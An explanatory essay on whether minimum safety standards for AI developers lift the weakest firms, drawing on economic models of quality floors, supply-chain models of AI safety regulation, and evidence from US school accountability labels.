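# Do minimum safety standards for AI developers raise the weakest performers?

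## What would it mean for a minimum standard to raise the weakest?

A minimum standard, or *floor*, is a level of quality or safety that every organisation it covers must reach to go on operating freely, whatever its rivals do. Governments may require a school to bring a given share of its pupils up to a test score, a bank to hold capital in proportion to its lending, or a meat plant to keep contamination below a given rate. A floor matters most to the *laggards*, the organisations at or near the bottom of the sector on the quality it is meant to protect. Supporters expect a floor to pull laggards up. It may also close them, send their customers to suppliers outside the rule, or lead them to raise their scores without getting better. A sector's published figures can look much the same in all of these cases.

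The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same question. One of them, Anthropic, popularised the idea of a "race to the top", in which a developer that succeeds commercially while taking safety seriously puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI (Nolan 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that the industry should not rely on this and needs minimum safety practices that "lift up the floor". He grants that competition fixes some problems, because customers complain about unreliable models, but he worries about developers that adopt safety practices late or never. Meta, for example, published its safety framework, a document on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, 17 months after Anthropic. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race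 to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more hopeful, arguing that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Both could be right, since better tools may exist without the weakest developer using them. In July 2026, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios 2026) reported on an assessment that found the largest developers had weakened key commitments, with grades from a C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A month later ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposed holding every covered developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards. Such standards are new for AI developers, but schools, banks and food plants have had them for decades.

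### How a floor works

A *performance standard* is a floor on results, such as a test score, a capital ratio or a contamination rate. A *process standard* is a floor on procedure: the organisation must, for instance, have a safety plan, publish it and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, locate the difference in the stage of an organisation's work at which the rule intervenes. Performance standards act on outputs. Process standards, which they call management-based regulation, act on planning. (In between sit rules that prescribe a particular technology or step.)

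One case is the hazard plan that the US Department of Agriculture requires from meat and poultry processors under rules it issued in 1996. The firm lists the hazards at every stage of processing and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce them. For each point, it sets a limit and decides how and how often to check it. It also writes down what it will do if a check shows a breach, including how it will find the cause and keep the affected product off the market. Government inspectors may examine the plan and records and take their own samples, but the firm doesn't need approval before it starts.

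Performance standards and process standards affect a weak firm differently. A performance standard lets the firm choose its methods and covers any bad result, whatever the cause, provided that someone can measure it. Coglianese and Lazer find process standards more suitable where firms vary a great deal and regulators have trouble monitoring outputs. But process standards are somewhat vague about what counts as good management. Under the hazard-plan rules, each firm chooses its own limits, so a weak firm helps set its own minimum. Performance standards have problems too, and Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, urges decision makers to examine enforcement and unintended consequences closely before adopting one.

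Any floor requires somebody to measure the organisations, set a cut-off, identify those below it, require *remediation* (what an organisation must do, or have done to it, to get back above the floor), and then sanction those that stay below. *The Impact of CSI Designation in ESSA Accountability Systems* (Atchison, Le Floch and colleagues, 2023) describes the American version for schools. Under a 2015 federal law, states score their schools on several measures and identify the lowest-performing 5% of those that receive Title I money, which is federal aid for schools with many poor pupils. The states publish the results and provide support. Each identified school must write and carry out an improvement plan, after which its pupils' results should rise. California, Florida and Ohio together identified almost 1,600 schools in 2018–19.

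A bottom 5% is a ranking rather than a floor, because some schools will always be in it, however good they all become, but much the same steps follow from either. The sequence that Atchison and colleagues set out ends with improvement and has no step for a school that fails to improve. A full scheme would add a sanction at that point, such as a fine, new management, the loss of a licence or closure, because a weak performer that expects no sanction can treat the required remedy as advice.

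### What laggards and their rivals can do

A minimum standard's designers hope that the weakest performers will improve. A weak performer may instead *exit*, by closing or leaving the market. It may improve only the measured result, as when a school drills pupils for the test or a factory cleans its production line on the day of the inspection. Or it may end up outside the rule, for example by moving to another jurisdiction or shrinking below the size at which the rule applies. Its customers can also switch to a supplier that the rule never covered. The movement of activity from covered organisations to ones the standard does not reach is called *displacement*, or leakage in the banking literature.

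A lot depends on which of these happens, as an invented example shows. Suppose eight good suppliers serve 80 customers, each with a 1% risk of an accident in a year, and two weak suppliers serve another 20 customers, each with a 5% risk. The expected number of accidents is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.8 a year. The government then introduces a minimum standard that allows an annual risk of no more than 2% per customer.

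| What the weak suppliers and their customers do | Expected accidents | Accident rate that the covered sector reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| The weak suppliers improve to 2% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| They report 2% but stay at 5% | 1.8 | 1.2% |
| They close, and all 20 customers go to good suppliers | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| They close, and 10 of the 20 go to uncovered suppliers with a 10% risk | 1.9 | 1.0% |

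The covered sector has the same excellent average of 1.0% in both closure cases, even though the floor prevents nearly half the accidents in one and accidents rise slightly above their pre-regulation level in the other. The covered average also makes the harmful closure look better than real improvement by the weak suppliers. To measure the floor's effect, an evaluator has to follow the customers, including those who no longer appear in the data.

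In the table, closure produces the fewest expected accidents when every customer moves to a good supplier, even though no weak organisation has improved. "Raising the weakest" can therefore mean either that weak organisations improve or that their customers end up better served. The second can happen without the first. In this example, each customer who goes to an uncovered supplier instead of a good one adds 0.09 expected accidents. Closure beats improvement only if no more than two of the 20 customers do so, and if nine or more do, the standard makes matters worse. The example also assumes, generously, that the good suppliers can take on 20 more customers without any loss of quality.

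The stronger performers may also change their behaviour. A supplier that used to win customers by being visibly safer than the weak ones may, once they improve, become safer still to stay distinct. Or it may decide that exceeding the legal minimum wastes money and let its safety fall towards that minimum. Economists have modelled both responses formally. Suppose the weak suppliers improve to a 2% risk. If the good ones respond by cutting their own risk to 0.5%, expected accidents fall to 0.8. If the good ones slide to 2% themselves, expected accidents come to 2.0, which is worse than having no minimum, even though every supplier now complies and the weak ones have improved as intended. This can happen because the good suppliers serve four times as many customers, so a small increase in their risk can outweigh a large reduction among the weak ones.

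### Telling improvement from luck

Comparing the weakest developers' results before and after they are found to fall below a minimum standard is misleading, and nearly always makes the standard look more effective than it is. A low score in any one year reflects both lasting weakness and bad luck, and the organisations with the lowest scores tend to have had both. The bad luck, on average, does not carry over to the following year, so the worst scorers tend to score better the next year even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this effect *regression to the mean*.

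The invented suppliers can show the size of the problem. Suppose each of the ten has ten customers, accidents strike independently, and the regulator flags any supplier that has an accident during the year. A weak supplier has a 40% chance of being flagged and a good one about 10%, but because there are eight good ones, on average roughly half of the flagged suppliers will be good ones that had a bad year. If no supplier then changes anything, about three in four of the flagged ones will have a clean record the next year, and an official who compared the two years would wrongly report that remediation works 75% of the time.

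Real measures can be about as noisy. *Volatility in School Test Scores* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) examined the scores of nearly 300,000 pupils in North Carolina's elementary schools. An average American elementary school had only 68 pupils in each grade, and chance differences in which children are in the grade make a school's mean score uncertain by about 0.22 *standard deviations* (SD, a measure of the spread of scores) in either direction. Schools differ so little from one another that this range runs from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools of that size. Illness, a few disruptive pupils or a dog barking outside on the day of the test add further noise. Kane and Staiger estimate that more than 70% of the variance in the yearly changes in scores for a given school and grade is transient. One of their cautionary cases is Provincetown, the Massachusetts district with the greatest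 improvement in the results released in 1999. The *Boston Globe* described at length the changes in teaching that might explain the improvement, but only 26 pupils at the town's high school had taken the tenth-grade test.

To get round this, researchers often use a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares organisations that scored just below a cut-off with those that scored just above it. Lee and Lemieux (2009), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, trace the method to a 1960 study of students who won merit awards for reaching a set test score. A school that misses the line by one point and a school that clears it by one point are, on average, nearly the same kind of school. Both are about equally likely to have had a bad year, so both should rebound by about the same amount. If the schools just below the line then do better than those just above, the required remediation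 is the likely cause. In symbols, where *X* is the score, *c* the cut-off and *Y* the later result, the effect is

τ = lim E[*Y* | *X* = *c* − ε] − lim E[*Y* | *X* = *c* + ε], as ε shrinks to zero from above.

The method works only if organisations cannot control their scores precisely, a condition that minimum standards make harder to meet. If they can, those just above the line will be the ones skilled or bold enough to place themselves there, and comparing them with those just below is no longer fair. Lee and Lemieux describe two checks: counting the organisations on each side of the line, because a cluster just above it suggests manipulation, and testing whether the two groups already differed before the scoring. Closures are a separate problem. If organisations below the line are more likely to close, a later comparison covers only the survivors and may show an improvement only because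 the worst have gone.

Even a clean regression discontinuity estimate measures the effect on organisations near the cut-off. It generally does not represent the effect on those whose scores lie further away, as *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) found that only 26 of 70 applications of the design in leading economics journals between 2020 and 2024 discussed this limit. The limit is a problem for studying minimum standards because people worry most about the schools or banks far below the line, while the design compares those that just miss it with those that just pass.

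Lee and Lemieux think the usual warning can be too pessimistic. They read the estimate as an average over all organisations, weighted by how likely each was to score near the cut-off. When scores are as noisy as Kane and Staiger found, a fairly weak school may well score near the cut-off in a lucky year, so the estimate provides some evidence about schools like it. It provides very little if the measure is precise. Nobody can observe the weights, so how widely a given result applies remains partly a matter of judgement.

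The design also leaves out any effect that is the same on both sides of the cut-off. If fear of a failing label makes the schools just above the cut-off work harder too, the gap between the groups will understate the floor's effect. The design can also miss displacement altogether, because the ten customers who went to uncovered suppliers at a 10% risk would appear in neither group.

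## What does economic theory predict?

The usual economic case for a minimum standard starts with buyers who cannot tell good suppliers from bad ones. They pay a price that reflects average quality, so better suppliers earn no more than worse ones. If the good suppliers can earn more doing something else, they leave, average quality falls, and the price falls with it. Economists call this a lemons market. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, showed that quality deteriorates like this quite generally when buyers know less than sellers. He found that minimum standards, such as a licence to practise, raise welfare in a number of cases, although they are generally not the best possible remedy.

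In an invented example, buyers would value four suppliers' services at $100, $80, $60 and $40 if they could tell them apart, and the suppliers could earn $78, $62, $47 and $31 in other work. Because buyers can't tell them apart, they offer the average value, $70. The best supplier can earn $78 elsewhere and leaves. That lowers the average to $60, so the second-best supplier, who can earn $62 elsewhere, leaves too. The two worst suppliers remain, at a price of $50. If the government then bars any service worth less than $60, the worst supplier must leave. The other three services have an average value of $80, and at that price the two best suppliers return and all three stay. Average quality rises from $50 to $80, although no supplier has improved.

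The result depends on good suppliers having better alternatives. In *A Theory of Minimum Quality Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Metzger agrees with Leland that lemons markets are a general phenomenon and that a floor may or may not be desirable. But Metzger finds that the market does not generally undersupply quality if suppliers' opportunity costs (what they give up by serving this market) fall as quality rises. Showing that buyers can't judge quality is therefore not enough to justify a floor.

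Leland also warned that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the example, the best supplier earns $80 under the $60 floor. If it could write the rule, it would prefer a floor of $100, which would make it the only supplier and raise the price to $100. The two excluded suppliers would have provided services worth $80 and $60 at a cost of $62 and $47, so excluding them wastes $31. A similar worry arises when leading AI developers help write rules that their smaller rivals must follow. Hazard plans in meat plants have the opposite problem, since a weak firm may make its plan too lax.

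Certifying good suppliers and letting buyers choose is a milder option than a minimum standard. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the model, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps. Certification lets buyers who don't mind low quality keep buying it cheaply. This is a weaker argument for certification when the concern is safety, because the person hurt in an accident may not be the buyer.

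### How stronger firms respond

In the example with four suppliers, nobody changes the quality of their service. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that choose their quality and reached a more hopeful result about both the lowest-quality and the highest-quality firms. Buyers in his model can see quality, and the simplest version has two firms.

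1. Two firms selling equally good products would have to compete hard on price. To avoid this, one firm chooses high quality and the other deliberately chooses low quality, so that they appeal to different customers.
2. The government sets a floor slightly above the quality of the weak firm, which raises its quality to comply.
3. The two products are now closer substitutes, so price competition becomes tougher. The strong firm raises its own quality to get away from its rival, even though it already met the standard.
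4. Higher quality costs more, so the strong firm moves up by less than the weak one did. The gap ends up narrower than before, and prices fall relative to quality.

Ronnen concludes that a minimum standard makes every consumer better off, that more people buy, and that everyone who buys chooses a better product than they would have without the standard. This is the most favourable prediction in the literature for a mild standard, since both the weaker and the stronger firm improve and no firm has to leave the market.

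Ronnen's result, however, assumes that firms compete on price and that better quality raises their fixed costs, such as product development, rather than the cost of each unit they sell. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) lets quality affect the cost of each unit. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) explains that the strong firm can then afford to move further ahead unless its unit cost rises sufficiently more than the weak firm's as both improve. If it does move further ahead, the floor may widen the gap between the products instead of narrowing it. Prices can rise by more than the extra quality is worth to consumers who care little about it, and total welfare can fall. But for a wide variety of cost functions, a moderate floor still raises welfare when firms compete on price.

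How firms compete matters more. In some industries, firms decide how much to produce or how much capacity to build, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition, and it is less intense than competing directly on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed costs from Ronnen's model but had the firms compete on quantity. He found that even a mildly restrictive standard reduces total welfare.

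A numerical example illustrates the difference, using the standard model of demand in this literature, in which each consumer buys at most one product. Suppose the amount consumers will pay for one unit of quality is spread evenly from $0 to $100. The strong firm offers 5 units of quality and the weak firm offers 1. A floor then raises the weak firm to 2 units, and the strong firm responds by moving to 5.2. The table uses the same qualities for both kinds of competition, so that only the form of competition differs.

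| | Price competition, no floor | Price competition, floor | Quantity competition, no floor | Quantity competition, floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong firm's price | $211 | $177 | $237 | $232 |
| Weak firm's price | $21 | $34 | $26 | $55 |
| Weak firm's price per unit of quality | $21 | $17 | $26 | $28 |
| Share of consumers who buy either product | 79% | 83% | 74% | 72% |

When firms compete on price, a minimum standard makes the weak firm's product better value, and more people buy. When they compete on quantity, the weak firm's product becomes slightly worse value and some people stop buying, because the strong firm faces a closer substitute and cuts its output by more than the weak firm increases its own.

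Napel and Oldehaver analyze the quantity model, in which the strong firm's quality is 2.8 times the weak firm's when there is no floor. When a floor forces the weak firm to improve, the strong firm raises its own quality only slightly, by at most about 5.5% of the weak firm's increase. Both firms' profits fall. The weak firm's profit reaches zero when the floor is about twice the quality it would have chosen freely, and it exits if the floor is any higher. Under price competition, however, the weak firm can gain from a mild floor, because the law commits it to a higher quality than it could credibly have promised and its rival raises its own quality in response.

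Ronnen's and Valletti's models therefore differ much more on welfare than on quality. In both, a mild floor raises the quality of both firms' products. The welfare loss in Valletti's model falls on the firms and some of their customers, and the calculation leaves out anyone else whom a better product might protect. Ronnen notes that his results favour minimum standards when high-quality products benefit third parties, and he gives safety products as the example. If a safer AI system mainly protects people who never bought it, a floor could be worthwhile even under quantity competition. That would depend on how large the protection is and on what happens to the customers who stop buying. In the model they go without, but in practice they may turn to a supplier that the standard doesn't cover.

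Even the welfare result for quantity competition isn't settled. Napel and Oldehaver show that a floor can make it harder for the two firms to collude, and the gain may outweigh the loss Valletti found. Other economists have found that under price competition a floor makes collusion easier or harder, depending on the costs. Using these models to predict how a floor on AI developers would affect welfare would require knowing how the developers compete, what safety costs them per customer and how likely they are to collude. It seems unlikely that any regulator knows all of this.

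### A floor on one link of the chain

Often one company trains a general AI model and another adapts it for a hospital, a bank or a travel agency. A law may set safety requirements for either company or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this choice in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a weak minimum standard that applies only to the company adapting the model can make the final product less safe.

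The players are a general developer and a specialist. They first bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer then builds the technology to some level of safety, the specialist either raises that level or leaves it, and the two share what the product earns. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute and buyers pay more for a safer product. Write β₀ for the safety that the developer supplies and β₁ for the safety of the final product. With the revenue and cost parameters equal to 1, and with the split fixed at one half to keep the arithmetic short, the profits are:

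Developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

Specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Each company receives half the revenue and pays the whole cost of its own safety work. That cost grows with the square of the amount of work, so each additional unit of work costs more than the one before. If either company withdraws, both earn zero.

Economists solve a game like this backward, starting with the specialist, which moves last. Each unit of safety it adds brings it half a unit of revenue, so it adds safety until the marginal cost reaches half a unit. This happens at 0.25, regardless of how much safety the developer supplied. The developer foresees this and knows that each unit it supplies will raise the final product's safety by one unit. It faces the same trade-off as the specialist, so it also supplies 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

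Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40, a level it already exceeds. This floor changes what happens if the developer supplies nothing. Without the floor, the specialist would add 0.25 and stop, and the developer would earn only 0.125. With it, the specialist has to reach 0.40 alone or abandon the product. Reaching 0.40 costs the specialist 0.16 and its share of the revenue is 0.20, so it complies and keeps a profit of 0.04. The developer collects the other 0.20 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned by contributing. It therefore supplies nothing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

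A second floor, of 0.25 on the developer, removes this option. The developer must supply 0.25, the specialist adds its usual 0.25, and the product returns to 0.50. The 0.40 floor no longer affects anyone's behaviour. The last row of the table shows a stricter pair of floors that Laufer and colleagues use as an example.

| Floors | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
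| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 on the developer, 0.40 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these parameters, any floor on the specialist alone between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. Below 0.375, the developer's half of the revenue is too small to make doing nothing worthwhile. Floors above 0.50 raise safety, but the specialist supplies most of it. At 0.60, for example, the developer supplies about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from walking away. The developer earns about 0.30, and the specialist earns nothing.

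Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level of safety backfires whenever costs take this squared form and both companies get some share of the revenue. This happens because a slight drop in safety loses the developer very little revenue but saves it a substantial part of its costs. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share. Bargaining over the split doesn't remove the effect. In the paper's example, with a floor of 0.49 on the specialist, the two companies agree on a split that gives the developer about 88% of the revenue. The developer's profit roughly doubles to 0.37, the specialist's falls to zero, and safety ends at 0.49. The drop in safety is tiny in that case, so the floor mostly moves money from the specialist to the developer. In simulations of nearly 50,000 games in which the companies also choose how well the product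 performs, some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining rules tested.

This is a version of the slide towards the legal minimum. In the model, the dangerous place to set a floor is a little below current practice. A cautious regulator might well start there, expecting the floor to do no harm.

The paper's results are more encouraging when both companies face a floor. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Without a floor, each does too little because half of the revenue from its safety work goes to the other. Both would gain if each promised to do more, but the specialist moves last and would then earn more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its promise. The developer knows this, so it can't rely on the promise unless a legal requirement makes it binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the one-attribute game,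 slightly raising both companies above their unregulated levels always leaves both better off, as long as each gets some of the revenue.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A less flattering explanation, based on Leland's warning, is that a company may want a standard its rivals cannot meet. Laufer and colleagues' model has only one developer, so it can't show which explanation is right, or whether a minimum standard would raise a weak developer towards a strong one. It shows what happens when a minimum standard constrains one company in a supply chain but not its supplier.

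### Why another model finds no backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of supply chain. It models one provider of a general AI model and at least two downstream firms that compete for customers. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, cost the downstream firms money. Both the provider and the firms can make accidents rarer by paying for additional safety training. The provider invests first and then bargains with each firm over a fee for access. The firms then add their own safety training and finally decide how much to produce.

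Minimum safety levels never reduce total safety investment in this model, whether they apply to the downstream firms or to the provider. For example, suppose accidents are costly enough that each downstream firm wants 100 units of safety training in its product. The provider has supplied 30, so the firm adds 70. A downstream minimum of 80 changes nothing, because the firm would reach 100 anyway. A minimum of 120 makes the firm add 90 instead of 70.

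A safety floor on the provider can have little effect. Suppose the firm wants 100 units of safety in total. If the law makes the provider supply 50, the firm adds the other 50 and the total stays at 100. Safety rises only if the provider's floor exceeds the total the firm wanted. A moderate floor on the provider can still raise the industry's total profit, because the provider's safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, and the provider tends to do too little of it when its fees don't fully reward it. Laufer and colleagues found a similar result for floors on both companies.

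Strict floors also reduce profits, so the downstream firms may decide not to use the AI model, or its provider may leave the market. The weak firm in the quantity model faces the same risk of exit, but here the firm leaving would be the sole supplier.

Tsoy says a floor backfires in the earlier paper because that paper uses a simplified cost function and doesn't directly model downstream competition and bargaining. There are also two more specific differences in the equations. The first is how the downstream company behaves when there is no floor. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist then adds 0.25 to safety however much the developer supplies, so if the developer supplies less, the final product is less safe and earns less. With a floor, the specialist makes up any shortfall, so the developer can profit by supplying less. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms make up the shortfall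 even without a floor because accidents cost them money, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to profit that way.

The models also differ in when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle the split before anyone invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it then supplies nothing. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing. If the provider has done less safety work, each downstream firm has to do more, gains less from the deal and agrees to a lower fee. Competition between the downstream firms seems to matter less for this result, because a single firm with the same accident costs would top up its safety training in the same way.

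The kind of risk probably determines which paper is closer to reality. A travel agency would plausibly fix a chatbot that embarrasses it, and would pay more for one that doesn't need fixing. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and looks only at smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. In a catastrophe, the damage might fall almost entirely on people outside the supply chain, so the downstream firm might have little reason to make up for safety the developer didn't provide. Tsoy's reassuring result would then have much less support. Laufer and colleagues' result may not hold for catastrophes either, because they assume that buyers pay more for each additional unit of safety, which is also doubtful for risks that buyers do not bear.

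### Assumptions about enforcement, and what researchers can test

All of these models rely on assumptions that make the regulator's job easier. In Leland's model, buyers cannot see quality, but whoever enforces the minimum standard must be able to. In Napel and Oldehaver's version of the quantity model, everyone learns both firms' qualities before production starts. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties, so a company either complies or abandons the product, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement through a well-designed audit. None of the models includes a firm that raises its measured safety without changing its true safety.

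The assumption matters a good deal in the worked AI example. If the specialist expects no penalty for ignoring the 0.40 floor, it will add 0.25 as before. The developer then has the same reason to contribute as it had without the floor, and final safety returns to 0.50. An unenforced floor therefore has no effect in this model. The outcome could be much worse if the specialist can cheat. Suppose that buyers pay for the safety level on a certificate and that the specialist can get a certificate for 0.40 without doing the work. The two companies could then share the revenue they would earn from a product that met the floor, even though neither had spent anything on safety.

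Researchers cannot observe total welfare or a company's true costs, but they can measure several of the predicted effects. Ronnen's model predicts that organisations well above a new floor will improve too, and that prices will fall relative to quality. The quantity model predicts that the strongest performers will hardly improve, that everyone's profits will fall and that, if the floor is high, the weakest will leave the market. A regression discontinuity study would miss improvement well above the floor, so researchers would have to compare strong performers in a regulated market with similar ones in a market without the floor. Schools, banks and food plants have faced floors for long enough to provide evidence on some of these predictions.

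The two economic models make different predictions that a natural experiment could test, particularly since laws often treat AI developers and downstream companies separately. Suppose a country sets a safety floor for downstream companies only, slightly below the level they already achieve. Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that developers will do less safety work, which researchers could check by testing the general models before downstream companies add safeguards. Tsoy's model predicts no change. If the floor applied only to developers, downstream companies would do less safety work in Tsoy's model but the same amount as before in Laufer and colleagues' model. Either test would be difficult to carry out well because there are few leading developers and their models change every few months for reasons unrelated to regulation.

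## Do schools improve when they are labelled as failing?

American schools are a good place to study how a minimum standard affects the weakest performers. States have scored almost every public school for more than two decades and required changes at those below a cut-off, so researchers can compare schools on either side of it.

### From a floor to a ranking

No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law, set a true minimum standard for schools. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school, and set a target for the share who reached proficiency. The target applied to the whole school and to particular groups of pupils within it, and it had to rise to 100% by 2013–14. Schools that missed it faced increasingly harsh consequences.

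No Child Left Behind required states to make 100% of pupils proficient, and officials came to expect that states would miss this target. Congress could not agree on a replacement, so in 2011 the Obama administration offered states waivers from the law's strictest requirements. *Differentiated Accountability and Education Production* (Hemelt and Jacob, 2017) counts 43 states with approved waiver plans by autumn 2015. Each had to name its weakest schools instead of aiming for 100%. At least 5% of Title I schools became "Priority Schools" for low results, and at least 10% became "Focus Schools", usually because some groups of pupils were far behind others. Priority Schools had to follow a federal turnaround model, which could mean replacing the principal or much of the staff. Focus Schools could choose almost any remedy backed by research. Neither label came with extra money.

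The change took many schools off the list. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, describes an analysis that found that the number of schools requiring intervention in 16 waiver states fell by 34% in a year. *NCLB Waivers Let Many Schools Escape Penalties, Study Says* (McNeil, 2014) reports that more than half of the schools at the old law's restructuring stage in 15 states did not appear on the new lists of the bottom 15%. These schools lost the label because the rule had changed, whether or not they had improved. Even for the schools still on the lists, states often did little of the remediation they had planned. Federal monitors faulted 17 of 35 states for not following through on their plans for Priority Schools (Education Week, 2014).

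The Every Student Succeeds Act of December 2015 kept the ranking and labels the bottom 5% of schools for "comprehensive support and improvement" (CSI). CSI schools must base their improvement plans on a needs assessment and adopt at least one "evidence-based" intervention, according to *School Accountability, Underfunding, and Inefficiency* (2025), a brief from the American Institutes for Research. The law requires little else of them.

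### The national effect

No Child Left Behind applied to every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) instead compared states that already had their own accountability systems with states that did not. The federal law changed less in the first group, so if scores rose faster where accountability was new, the law was probably the reason. They used scores from a national test that played no part in judging schools, and found that the law raised fourth-graders' results in mathematics but found no such gain in reading.

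Other evidence from the period is also moderately favourable. *School Performance, Accountability and Waiver Reforms* (Dee and Dizon-Ross, 2017) cites a National Research Council survey which concluded that test-based incentives tend to bring gains, though not necessarily transformational ones. It also cites work by Hanushek and Raymond on the years before the federal law, which found no apparent improvement in states that published school results without attaching labels or sanctions.

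Unlike a regression discontinuity, the national comparison includes any effect that fear of the label has on schools above the line. But it cannot show how the label affects schools that receive it, so researchers have to estimate that by comparing schools just above and just below the cut-off.

### An F in Florida

Florida began grading its schools from A to F in 1999. If a school received an F, an outside team evaluated it, the state gave it technical help, and its pupils might receive vouchers to go elsewhere. *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues, 2007) examined both the test scores and what the schools had changed. The researchers compared 35 elementary schools that received an F with other low-performing schools that received a D, controlling for differences between pupils and between schools. They also surveyed the principals of all the state's public schools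 in 2001–02 and 2003–04, and 70% replied.

Scores rose more in the F schools, and the difference stayed statistically significant after adjusting for regression to the mean. The difference appeared both on the state test that determined the grades and on the Stanford-10, a test that carried no consequences. Schools that received another F gained more than first-time F schools. The surveys suggest that principals did more than drill pupils. F schools tended to increase teaching time, give teachers more time to plan together, reorganise the timetable and concentrate on low-performing pupils. They also narrowed the curriculum somewhat towards the tested subjects.

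To find out how much the surveyed changes mattered, Rouse and colleagues estimated the gain from an F with and without them in the calculation. If the changes explain the gain, including them should shrink the estimate. It shrank by at least 15% in reading and at least 38% in mathematics. If an F raised mathematics scores by 0.10 SD, for instance, the surveyed changes would account for at least 0.038 SD. Up to 0.062 SD would then be due to other things, such as greater effort, outside help or test preparation.

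Betebenner (2008), in a published review of the study, praised its data and accepted its methods but objected to its causal language. The surveyed changes are only correlated with the gains, and something else may have changed in the same schools. Both tests were highly standardised, so practice for one could also have helped with the other. The analysis does not separate the effect of vouchers from that of the other sanctions and help, although the title mentions vouchers. Betebenner also argued that schools have some control over their grades, which weakens the comparison at the cut-off.

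The objection about control seems less serious than the one about vouchers. Schools able to push themselves over the line would end up among the D schools, so the F schools would be compared with a stronger group. That would more likely hide a gain than create one. But the F combined several measures, and the study can't separate their effects. New York City, which also gave its schools letter grades at the time, had a similar result. Research by Rockoff and Turner, cited by Dee and Dizon-Ross, found that a low grade there led to significant gains in reading and mathematics within a year.

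### Three states, three results

The waivers allowed researchers to test similar labels in different states, with very different results.

Hemelt and Jacob studied Michigan, where officials assigned the Priority and Focus labels using past results that schools could no longer alter. Neither label had an appreciable effect on achievement, staffing or which pupils attended, though there was some evidence that Priority status harmed the stronger pupils. Focus status briefly and slightly narrowed the gap in mathematics between high and low achievers, as intended, but only because the high achievers got worse. The low achievers did not improve.

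Dee and Dizon-Ross found no measurable effect of Focus status in Louisiana in any of three years. They had expected a stronger response there than from Focus status alone, because Louisiana's Focus Schools also received a well-publicised F and the state had a district that could take over failing schools. By the third year, the Focus Schools seemed to be doing somewhat worse than other low performers, although most of those differences were not statistically significant. As possible reasons, they suggest that policy was uncertain, that state and local officials may not have carried out the reforms as designed, and that Louisiana's own goals differed from the federal ones. Few people may have learned anything new from an F, since Louisiana had been publishing school scores and labelling the lowest "academically unacceptable" since around 1999.

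*The Effects of School Reform Under NCLB Waivers* (Bonilla and Dee, 2017) found that Focus status in Kentucky raised the share of pupils who were proficient by 17% in mathematics and 9% in reading, relative to the existing rate. In a school where 40% of pupils were proficient in each subject, the figures would rise to about 47% and 44%. Pupils gained throughout the range of achievement, so schools had not simply coached those just below the pass mark. The result also held up when Bonilla and Dee checked whether a change in which pupils attended could explain it.

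Bonilla and Dee's main explanation for the gains is Kentucky's unusually explicit planning process. Each school had to assess its needs, decide which were most urgent, and choose activities to address them. It then had to name a person responsible for each activity, set a timetable and identify the funding. All Kentucky schools wrote such plans and put them online, but Focus Schools' plans also had to include specific strategies for closing gaps between pupils, time for teachers to study data together, and training that matched the plan. Districts had to help with the needs assessment, and a special unit in the state education department helped schools write and carry out their plans. Bonilla and Dee found evidence that the planning and the teacher training both contributed to the gains.

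Kentucky also measured gaps differently, by combining pupils from several groups that had traditionally done badly, including poor, disabled, Black and Hispanic pupils, into one "super subgroup". A group needed at least 25 pupils to count, so combining groups brought many small rural schools into the system. It also gave schools less reason to concentrate on one group at the expense of the others, which may have encouraged them to improve teaching for everyone.

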